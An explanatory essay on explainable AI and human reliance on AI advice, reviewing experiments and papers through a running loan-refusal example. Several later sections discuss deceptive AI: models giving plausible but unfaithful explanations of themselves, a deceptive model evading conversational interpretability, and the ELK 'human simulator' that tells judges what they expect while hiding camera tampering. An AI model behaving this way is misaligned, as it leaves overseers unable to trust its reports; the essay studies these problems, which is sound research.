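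Across experiments, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on these features and more on how people and AI divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance.

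That advice may go too far for explanations. The experiments in the meta-analysis differed in many other ways, including their tasks, participants and kinds of AI. Almost 98% of the variation in the results for complementary performance reflected something other than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations might depend on the type of AI, but had too few studies to find out. Explanations could help in some situations and do harm in others, and still have an average effect near zero. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) still describes the findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or negative effects.

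### The evidence in favour of explanations

Explanations might help when people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that most of the experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn. People and AI working together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when experiments provided both explanations and feedback on whether decisions had been right, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when experiments provided explanations without feedback.

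The proposed reason is plausible. If an explanation lists a short time in the job as a factor, an officer without feedback can only judge whether this sounds sensible. She might learn from feedback that the model is often wrong about people who have just finished a degree, and start checking for this.

But the reanalysis can't show that the explanations caused the better results, because feedback wasn't randomly assigned across the experiments. Bansal and colleagues' experiment fits the favourable pattern, since participants received feedback after every decision and, when they also had explanations, did better than either the person or the model alone. But participants who had feedback without explanations did just as well. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after each decision, and their explanations didn't improve accuracy either. The reanalysis calls for experiments that vary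 people's opportunities to learn.

Müller's review includes more direct evidence about learning. In two studies, people who saw saliency maps while learning to distinguish very similar categories of images classified images more accurately in a later test. The maps taught people where to look, although maps rarely help people decide about a single image with an AI's advice. An officer might similarly learn more from studying explained cases during her training than from reading an explanation beside each new application.

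Explanations have sometimes helped with actual decisions too. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) in which visitors to an art festival made better decisions in a mushroom-picking task when they had explanations. A person deciding whether a mushroom is safe can compare the explanation with the mushroom itself. An officer can confirm that Ana missed a payment, but not that she will default.

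She would also struggle to get the kind of feedback participants received in the experiments. The lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it will never find out whether Ana would have repaid, because it refused her the loan.

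## When can an explanation help a person catch a model's error?

Explanations may have helped people pick mushrooms because people could check the model's answers themselves. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that differences in people's ability to do this explain much of the conflict between studies of explanations. In their view, an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the model's answer, and it has to make checking the answer easier than working it out herself.

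### A route that anyone can check

In their main example, an AI system says there is a way through a maze. Someone who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, for many problems in computer science, finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

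A legal route proves that there is a way through, but there may still be one even if the route given crosses a wall.

Answers that people can check may make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, with help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the system is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself:

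0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

She now does better than she would alone, unless she would have got all of the system's correct answers anyway.

Ana's explanation doesn't allow this kind of check. The officer can confirm that 20 + 12 + 8 − 2 makes 38, and that Ana's record contains a missed payment, but neither fact shows whether Ana will default. The explanation may look just as sensible when the model is wrong about her as when it is right. The officer might reject a prediction because its explanation looks odd, but a prediction can be right even when the reasons behind it are bad. Even if the prediction is wrong, she still has to assess the application from scratch.

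Two explanations can have the same format but differ in whether they let a reader check the model's answer. Suppose a system highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia to show where Einstein was born. A reader can confirm the answer from those words alone. If the system highlights praise for the special effects to show that a film review is positive, the reader has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may have hated everything else.

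Faithfulness matters less on this account, at least for a single decision. The route through the maze would be just as useful if another program had drawn it after the system gave its answer.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but there the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation.

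Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from a maze and four kinds of question answering, all tasks with an already settled right answer. We can't tell from the list whether people succeeded because of the explanations or because of the tasks.

Whether a loan is repaid also depends partly on luck. Suppose two applicants have identical records, the model predicts that both will repay, and only one does. By the usual definition, an officer who accepted both recommendations overrelied on the model in one case but not the other, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she accepted advice when the model was more likely than she was to be right. They compare this to a photographer who trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. An officer could learn from past results which kinds of applicants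 the model judges badly, without seeing an explanation of each decision.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it. The researchers suggest that this is why written arguments didn't help with the law questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

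Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each correct answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always leads her to the right answer. Checking is then worth

(1.00 − 0.80) × 50 = 10 cents

She should check the AI's answer if she would rather make the effort than lose 10 cents. If a correct answer paid only 1 cent, checking would be worth a fifth of a cent. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking would be worth half a cent even at the higher rate. A sensible person might therefore check less as the AI improves, and miss a larger share of the mistakes it still makes.

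Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

Four of the experiments measured overreliance:

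| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| A drawn route and no explanation, in mazes of three sizes | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in the others |
| A drawn route and written directions ("left, up, right…") | People overrelied less with the drawn route, in both medium and large mazes |
| Routes that made mistakes more or less obvious | Nobody overrelied when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
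| Rewards of 1 cent and 50 cents for each correct answer | People overrelied less when they could earn 50 cents |

The researchers had expected the drawn route to help in medium mazes too. They say it didn't because these mazes weren't hard enough for the route to save people much work. Written directions described the same route but did no better than no explanation. The blue route's perfect result is less certain because only 15 people saw it and the experiment was exploratory.

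The fifth experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation, or fewer credits if they also saw its explanation. The difference in credits changed after each choice until participants valued the two options about equally. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. This suggests that participants valued explanations for saving them work.

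These are the clearest experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance, but every mistake the AI made was visible on the page. A SHAP chart has nothing like the wall to reveal a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods like SHAP don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right. If Ana's lender paid its officers a bonus for catching mistakes, they might study the charts for longer and still not find any.

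### Making people think first

If people skip explanations to save effort, a designer can make skipping harder. Doctors sometimes use checklists or planned pauses to avoid jumping to a diagnosis. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing to advice from an AI system.

In the study, 199 participants looked at photos of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also suggested replacements and estimated how similar they would taste and how much carbohydrate they would cut.

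Some participants saw this advice immediately. The researchers compared them with people who used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the advice.
- They had to make their own choice first, and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

The three designs had similar results, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
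|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI in this part of the task, but people still corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes than they would have avoided working without the AI. Their overall accuracy didn't improve either. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient slightly less often with forcing than without, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the reduction in overreliance was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

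People found the forcing designs more complex and, on average, trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI advice, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the design its users preferred might therefore pick one that led them to miss more mistakes.

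Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing had mainly helped the half who scored higher. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised that half's accuracy on the complete task from 2% to 11%. The lower half's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

But both halves got better at finding the right ingredient. The half who enjoyed thinking more improved by 21 percentage points and the other half by 17, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The people who enjoyed thinking more also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated both about the same.

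Forcing may have worked here because participants could check the AI's answer against the photo. The AI's mistakes came from missing a visible ingredient, such as the rice, which a participant could notice by looking for herself. A loan officer who has to wait 30 seconds might look more closely at Ana's application, but it doesn't contain the most important fact, which is whether she will repay.

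### Evidence without a recommendation

If a system doesn't recommend an answer, people have no recommendation to copy. In 2023, Miller proposed that systems stop recommending a single answer and instead help people test their own ideas. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one in which the system provides evidence for and against each possible outcome and leaves the decision to the person.

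Suppose the officer thinks Ana will repay because she knows that Ana left her last job to nurse a parent. She could ask the system for evidence for and against repayment. It might list Ana's savings in favour and her missed payment against. The officer could then ask for the evidence for and against default. This is meant to help her weigh both possibilities instead of fixing on the first answer she sees.

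Another of Fok and Weld's mazes shows why evidence about every option could help. The task is to find which of three exits is closest. If the system draws only a route to the exit it recommends, the person can't tell whether another exit is closer, but she can compare the exits if it draws the shortest route to each. Fok and Weld predict that only the explanation with all three routes would help, but they didn't test this. They also class Miller's approach as a kind of cognitive forcing and warn that such methods take more mental effort.

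The proposal works less well for loans than for mazes. If the lender leaves out the model's recommendation but shows the officer its attributions for Ana as evidence, the officer can add them to the base value, get 38%, and follow the recommendation anyway. Leaving out the recommendation also doesn't make it easier to check whether Ana will repay.

Warren and colleagues describe Miller's approach as theoretical and say that few studies have tested how people use evidence. In their own pilot, they asked participants whether claims were true and gave them an AI system's verdict and explanation, along with the documents these were based on. The first three participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. People may be willing to decide from evidence when they have time to read it, but three people are too few to establish that.

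For the main study, the researchers changed the task so that participants would pay attention to the AI. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labeled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the model's verdict or call for more research. Participants in every group could open two documents on the same screen.

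One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
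| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Reported using the documents | 71% | 65% | 68% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. But people who had explanations were less likely to open all the documents, so the explanations may have saved them some reading without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest this is because the explanations referred to specific passages, which made it easier to spot when the AI had misread them.

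Participants reported using the documents for 68% of their decisions and the explanations for 52%. Only three people never opened a document. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites, they clicked on sources no more than 28% of the time. The difference fits the cost-benefit account, though people may also take fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions.

The study can't show that having documents reduced overreliance, because every group had them. Participants still accepted more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts. Calling for more research doesn't prove that a participant had found a mistake, since someone who did this every time would avoid overreliance without ever settling a claim.

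Documents can mislead people too. The researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A system that quoted true passages out of context could exploit this. In this task, the people who trusted the AI least were the most likely to use the documents, so people who trusted it more, and had more need to check its answers, may have checked them less.

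### Testing the model instead of explaining it

So far, verification has meant one person checking one answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), uses the word for testing a whole system. It argues that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Instead, experts in the relevant field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, using agreed procedures, and certify how well it performs. People could then rely on the system without understanding it, much as patients rely on a drug that has passed its trials.

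They also argue that an explanation of a black box must be unfaithful, or at least that nobody can know it is faithful. A post-hoc explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box.

This argument counts against explanations presented as reproducing the whole model, but an explanation can be narrower. The lender can verify that Ana's output would be 26% without the missed payment by changing that entry and rerunning the model. That explanation is exactly true, though it doesn't make the network any easier to read.

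A review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021 found that most gave shallow explanations and that few let users explore and adapt the system, the feature that contributed most to understanding. Testing a model's predictions is another way to find errors, and it avoids the problem of luck because nobody has to know how a particular loan will turn out. If a lender's model gives 1,000 borrowers each a 20% risk of default, about 200 of them should default. An expert can check that once the loans have ended, even though no loan officer could have checked any of the predictions when they were made.

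But the lender can run this test only on people who got a loan, so it has no results for people like Ana, whom the model's mistakes could hurt most. To find out whether 38% is accurate, it would have to lend to some applicants it expects to lose money on, or use records from before it introduced the limit.

### When a correct prediction isn't enough

A model can also pass the test and still have a serious fault. The cancer classifier that had learned to use the hospital's name would do well on new scans from the same hospitals but might fail on scans from another one. If a saliency map highlights the name, engineers have a reason to test the classifier at other hospitals before anyone relies on it there.

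The same goes for the lender's model that gave applicants 9 points off for using a laptop. Its predictions would match the old loan records, so the lender could certify it. An engineer who saw "laptop: −9" could predict that the model would get worse as soon as applicants learned of the penalty. Fok and Weld accept this use of explanations. They limit their argument to people making individual decisions, and they think explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits. Afroogh and colleagues also see a role for technical analysis of models, though not as a way to win users' trust.

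Engineers need both outcome comparisons and explanations to address bias. Comparing refusal rates can show that carers are refused more often than other applicants, but not why. If attributions show that time in the job accounts for most of the difference, the engineers know what to change first and can rerun the comparison to see whether the change worked.

Tests are least able to replace explanations when Ana wants to contest the refusal of her application. A model that is accurate for thousands of applicants can still be wrong about her because her record is wrong. Perhaps her bank logged a payment as missed when it was only a day late. An explanation that mentions the missed payment would help her discover the mistake, but a certificate of the model's accuracy wouldn't.

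The officer can't use that line to check whether Ana will default. Ana can compare it with her bank statements in a few minutes.

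## What changes when users' reactions shape the explanation?

If Ana's bank statement shows that her payment was only a day late, she will probably write back to the lender. The lender could use her reply to decide what to tell her next, as a good loan officer would in a conversation. It could also use ratings from thousands of applicants to decide what kind of letter to send everyone, or to train a program that writes the letters.

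Both arrangements put a human in the loop, so the result depends on what a person does as well as on the model. But in a conversation, the explanation can address what one person has misunderstood, while ratings mostly record what many people liked.

### An explainer that forms a picture of its listener

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help people understand them through conversation. The model would take the initiative, for example by offering a clarification nobody asked for. It would also keep track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and use this to improve the user's mental model of the system. The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals.

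Suppose the lender gives Ana a chatbot that can run the lender's scoring model. The chatbot tells her that the missed payment added 12 points, and she replies that 12% of the decision is too little to matter. If the chatbot kept track of what she understood, it could detect that she had mistaken points of risk for a share of the decision. It could tell her that her risk would have been 26% without the missed payment, then ask her to guess what would happen to Ben. A letter can't respond to her mistake this way, because the lender doesn't know in advance which mistake she will make.

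The model's picture of the user can be as simple as the conversation so far, or it can be an organised record of what she understands. Without either, the model would have to guess what she needs or explain everything at length. Kim and colleagues compare this to a chatbot whose user has to keep reminding it that she doesn't know string theory.

Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, so it gives her puzzles slightly harder than she could solve alone. Researchers had already taught grandmasters some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person, but without this kind of conversation between program and player.

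Conversation doesn't guarantee that the model describes itself correctly. Kim and colleagues write that language models have little insight into why they do well or badly, much as native speakers can talk fluently without being able to state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person's questions would help both the person and the model find out why. *KnowThyself* (2025), by Prasai, Du and colleagues, describes another design, in which the chatbot consults tools that inspect the model. One language model rephrases the user's question, a router passes it to a specialised tool, and the system turns the tool's output into an explanation. The chatbot could still describe the output badly, but an engineer could check the description against the output.

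Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if a model is trying to deceive people, and they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two. Researchers could alter a model's internals while asking it what had changed, then compare its answers with the actual changes. This would make it harder for a deceptive model to give consistent answers.

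### Why two conversations give two results

A SHAP program gives every reader of Ana's case the same numbers, but a conversation about the case could differ greatly from person to person. One loan officer might ask how the model treats carers, while another might ask only about savings and never learn that time in the job matters. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", because the person's responses are part of the method that produces the explanation.

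If each of ten replies could take the conversation in one of three directions, the number of possible conversations would be

3¹⁰ = 59,049

The language model adds further variation because slightly different wording can change its answer. Researchers therefore can't easily repeat a conversation or change one part while keeping the rest the same.

The lender could still assign officers at random to a conversation or a chart and test how well each group predicts the model's outputs afterwards. That would measure how well the conversations work on average for people like those officers. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of test. They also suggest using language models in place of people during development, although language models have often made different predictions from human readers.

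Conversations also make it harder for people to discuss the same explanation. Two experts can argue over one saliency map, but each would have a separate conversation with the model. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model summarize the conversation at the end. The lender would probably do better to keep the full transcript for the regulator, because a summary by the same program could leave out whatever it had explained badly.

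Kim and colleagues note that a model's picture of the user can also affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. If the chatbot inferred that Ana knew little about credit, it might simplify its answer by leaving out her time in the job, and she would have no way to know that it gave better-informed applicants a fuller answer.

### Does interaction help people understand?

Afroogh and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman as evidence that interaction contributes most to understanding. The study itself supports a weaker claim. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, ranked explanations by how far they should help users work out a system for themselves. In the loan case, their seven levels might look like this:

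| Level | What the lender's system would provide |
|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | A list of the features it used |
| 2. Successes | Past applicants it judged correctly |
| 3. Failures | Past applicants it judged wrongly |
| 4. Reasoning | The rules it follows |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | The reasons it judged those applicants wrongly |
| 6. Exploration | What would happen if an applicant's details were different |
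| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way for users to correct the system or its explanations, which then improve |

The order comes from theory and from research on learning. People remember material better when they think about its meaning, and explaining things to themselves helps them learn about complex systems. Decades of work on tutoring software also suggest that a good tutor has to help students compare cases and reflect on them.

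Hoffman and colleagues then used the scale to score 34 systems from their published descriptions. Eleven reached the top two levels, but the researchers didn't test whether people understood those systems better than the others, which they list as a question for future experiments. Of the 165 reports in their initial search, only 11 described experiments with human participants.

A high score doesn't always require interaction. One system at level 6 told loan applicants that they would have got the loan with an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000. The program chose that comparison, and a printed letter could have contained the same sentence. The scale gives good reasons to expect interaction to help, but someone still has to measure whether it does.

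### Choosing letters by their ratings

Suppose the lender asks applicants to rate their letters. It tries two kinds of letter on 1,000 refused applicants, all with a missed payment. The missed payment raised the predicted risk most for 600 of them, and applying on a phone instead of a laptop raised it most for the other 400.

Letter A names the biggest factor for each applicant. Letter B always names the missed payment. Applicants find a missed payment a sensible reason and give it an average of 4 out of 5, but they give the phone only 1.5. The average ratings are then

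Letter A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.0

Letter B: 4.0

A lender that chose by ratings would send letter B, even though letter B names the biggest factor only 60% of the time and letter A names it every time. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead applicants. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would only make the lender more certain that applicants prefer letter B.

The low ratings were also useful, because the people who disliked being judged on their phones had noticed a real weakness in the model, which relied on a feature that predicts repayment without causing it. Once the lender switched to letter B, the complaints would stop, but the model would still penalise people for their phones.

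Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, called an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user. A persuasive explanation isn't necessarily dishonest, since shortening an explanation so that people can follow it counts as persuasion in this sense. But Herman warned that if users misunderstand the model, explanations that agree with their misunderstanding can score better in user tests. Researchers may then publish and copy the highest-scoring methods without knowing why they scored well.

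Herman proposed two ways to keep the problem under control, though she ran no experiment. In the first, a program would produce the most accurate explanation it could in a given format, such as a decision tree with 40 levels of questions, and then cut it down to 10 levels for the reader. An auditor could measure how much accuracy was lost in the cutting.

The second is to write the user's expectations into the formula that selects explanations. The program would add this term to its measure of how badly an explanation fits the model:

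C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

The sum runs over a set of cases, and C, between 0 and 1, is how much the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Suppose explanation A fits the model perfectly but has a squared difference of 10 from the user's expectations. Explanation B has an error of 4 against the model but a difference of only 1 from the user. The lower total wins:

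| C | Explanation A | Explanation B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 × 10 = 0 | 4 + 0 × 1 = 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | B |

The more confident the user is, the more the formula favours what she already believes. Unlike with ratings, the designer can see this happening and choose a smaller C. But Herman admits that finding out what each user expects would take a lot of resources, and that the formula would leave out any influence nobody had thought to include.

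*Explaining Explanations* (2018) took up Herman's warning and recommended testing a method at several levels of detail, from the simplest description to the most complete. Letter B would do badly on this test because a more detailed version would mention the phone.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people would trust a bad model if they saw a carefully chosen explanation of it. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

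The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. The model was a readable list of rules, so some participants could see the model itself. Others saw one of three explanations, which were also lists of rules. Each explanation had high fidelity, meaning its rules nearly always gave the same prediction as the model.

| What participants saw | Race and gender? | Jail and missed court dates? | Fidelity | Would trust the model enough to use it |
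|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten per group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons showed that they mainly looked for race and gender. They had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most still trusted a model they would have rejected if they had seen it.

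The third explanation could be so accurate because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity, matching a model's predictions, and still be unfaithful to the model's reasons.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when this is possible. Suppose Ana's lender uses a forbidden feature, and three things are true:

- The best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model about 1% of applicants.
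- The best model without the forbidden feature disagrees with the lender's model about 2% of applicants.
- Explaining that cleaner model in acceptable terms adds 1 percentage point of disagreement.

There must then be an acceptable-looking explanation that disagrees with the lender's model about no more than

1 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 6% of applicants

The 2% counts twice because the proof goes from the lender's model to the cleaner one and back. If the regulator accepts any explanation with at least 94% fidelity, the lender can leave out the forbidden feature and still pass.

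In a follow-up, six other law students could explore different explanations of the bail model. They could ask how it treated defendants of different races, for example, and the program would arrange its answer by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is more direct evidence for interaction than the seven-level scale because it measured what people concluded, though from only six people. Interaction may have helped because the students could choose the question, so the explanation couldn't leave out the subject they cared about.

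### Choosing among methods that disagree

A lender could pick a convenient explanation from existing methods instead of designing a misleading one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six post-hoc methods on eight models and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed about the same model. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% said they had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled way in which practitioners resolved them.

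Suppose three methods rank Ana's time in her job first, second and fifth among the factors in her refusal. A lender worried about complaints from carers could use the method that ranks it fifth for all its letters. It could truthfully tell the regulator that it used a well-known method and hadn't altered the results. American rules on credit refusals already leave lenders a similar choice between two comparisons that can put different reasons first.

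If a lender with no such motive tried all three methods on applicants and kept the one they rated highest, it would tend to choose the method that most often gave reasons applicants already found acceptable.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. The lender would then have fewer explanations to choose from. But methods that agree can still be wrong, since they can share the same fault. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because methods can measure different things. SHAP and a counterfactual can correctly give Ana's missed payment different numbers, and forcing them to match would hide a difference she might need to know about.

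### When a language model explains itself

A language model that explains its own answers can give whatever reason sounds best, because nothing in the format ties the reason to the calculation behind the answer. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies Herman's distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. It notes that researchers usually treat feature attributions as descriptive but often interpret free-text explanations as persuasive, because these are meant to be plausible. Models also learn from human writing, which contains misconceptions and explanations that skip steps, so they may reproduce both.

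Recent experiments support this suspicion. People who read models' written reasoning usually misjudged which sentences had influenced later ones. *Would this change your answer?* found that models' confident claims about what would have changed their answers were often wrong.

Developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. The lender's two letters show how this could go wrong. If raters can't see how an answer was produced, they can reward its explanation only for seeming plausible. Training would then favour plausible explanations whether or not they were faithful, and even an explanation of a wrong answer could earn a good rating.

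The letters don't show how large this effect is in real chatbots, or whether it outweighs the benefits of the training. Raters catch many mistakes, and training on their ratings can make answers more accurate. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give people answers from the same model before and after this training and compare how often they accepted wrong ones. A higher average rating wouldn't be enough to show the effect, because it could come from better answers or from more convincing mistakes.

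### Answering as the judge would

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an extreme version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe. They imagine a program that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. People would use its predictions to choose actions with good results. But some actions could tamper with the cameras, so that the video looked fine while something terrible happened out of sight.

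The predicting program might contain information about the tampering, because it would need that information to predict the video. To extract it, people could train a second program, called a reporter, to read the first program's internal state and answer questions. They would ask the reporter about situations they understood and reward it for answering as they would.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that this training could produce. One is a direct translator, which converts the information inside the predicting program into terms that people understand. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault:

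| What happens | A person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | It's there | It's there | It's there |
| Someone takes it in view of the camera | It's gone | It's gone | It's gone |
| Someone takes it and tampers with the camera | It's there | It's gone | It's there |

In the first two cases, the reporters give the same answers, so people's ratings can't separate them. In the third, the reporters' answers differ, but a person who trusts the video would mark the direct translator wrong. Adding more cases like the third would therefore make things worse unless people had another way to find out what happened. If people train only on cases they are sure about, the two reporters get the same ratings, and the training could produce either one.

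The human simulator may even have an advantage, since the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which it is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predicting program's internal state changes, because a human simulator might keep giving the same answer. But a reporter could pass this test without revealing anything more about the diamond. It could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

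This is a thought experiment about systems that understand a situation better than the people judging them, so it doesn't show what any particular reporter would learn. Ana's lender has an easier problem. If its officers wrongly believe that missed payments explain every refusal, they will give high ratings to an explanation program that always agrees with them. But the lender can check the explanations by changing "phone" to "laptop" in an application and running the model again. The Alignment Research Center's problem is hardest where nobody can run such a check.

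### Rewarding prediction instead of approval

Users' reactions can also improve a system if the lender measures what people can do instead of what they like. In the earlier example, someone who had read letter B would expect switching to a laptop to make no difference. She would be wrong, and a prediction test could reveal this even if she loved the letter.

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used such a test to choose between models. They first trained many models and kept those above a set level of accuracy. They then measured how long people took to work out what a model would predict for a given case, and scored each model like this:

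score = longest time allowed − average time taken

If the limit is 60 seconds, a decision tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. A readable tree is its own explanation, so the explanation can't score higher by misrepresenting the model.

Testing every model on people would take too long, so a program estimated how long people would need for each untested model, based on its similarity to models already tested. It then subtracted the uncertainty from each estimate and picked the model with the lowest result to test next. Suppose the estimates are 25 seconds, give or take 2, for one tree and 28 seconds, give or take 8, for another. The results are 23 and 20, so the program picks the second tree, which is probably slower but might be much faster.

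The researchers ran ten rounds of this with two sets of decision trees. One set predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. People's response times fell over the rounds with both sets. Practice seems to explain little of the drop, though the evidence for this comes from only one person, who became about 2 seconds faster after taking the same quiz ten times.

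For mushrooms, the process selected the trees with the fewest branching points and shortest paths, but for incomes, it selected those that used the fewest features. No single count would have selected both. In simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that measuring the right quality on a few cases could work better than measuring the wrong one precisely. This supports asking people, even though their answers are noisy and expensive to collect.

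The participants were machine-learning researchers, who would find a decision tree easier to follow than Ana would. A pilot with online workers was not cost-effective because the results varied too much from person to person. Lage and colleagues concluded that such studies should involve the people who will use the model, but those people could be harder to recruit for a long series of quizzes.

The method also works less well for a neural network, which people can't trace by hand. Lage and colleagues proposed showing people a small decision tree that imitates the network around one case. People's speed would then depend on the tree, which could be easy to follow and still get the network's reasons wrong. Where the network's answer varied too little near a case for the program to fit a tree, the formula gave the network the highest possible score without asking anyone. The researchers tried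 this version only in simulations.

Even for a readable tree, the score measures only how long participants took to follow it. They had the tree in front of them, so they could follow its branches without remembering anything about it or considering whether its questions made sense. A tree whose only question was whether the applicant had used a phone would be very quick to follow. If phone users had defaulted often enough for that tree to meet the accuracy requirement, it would probably be chosen.
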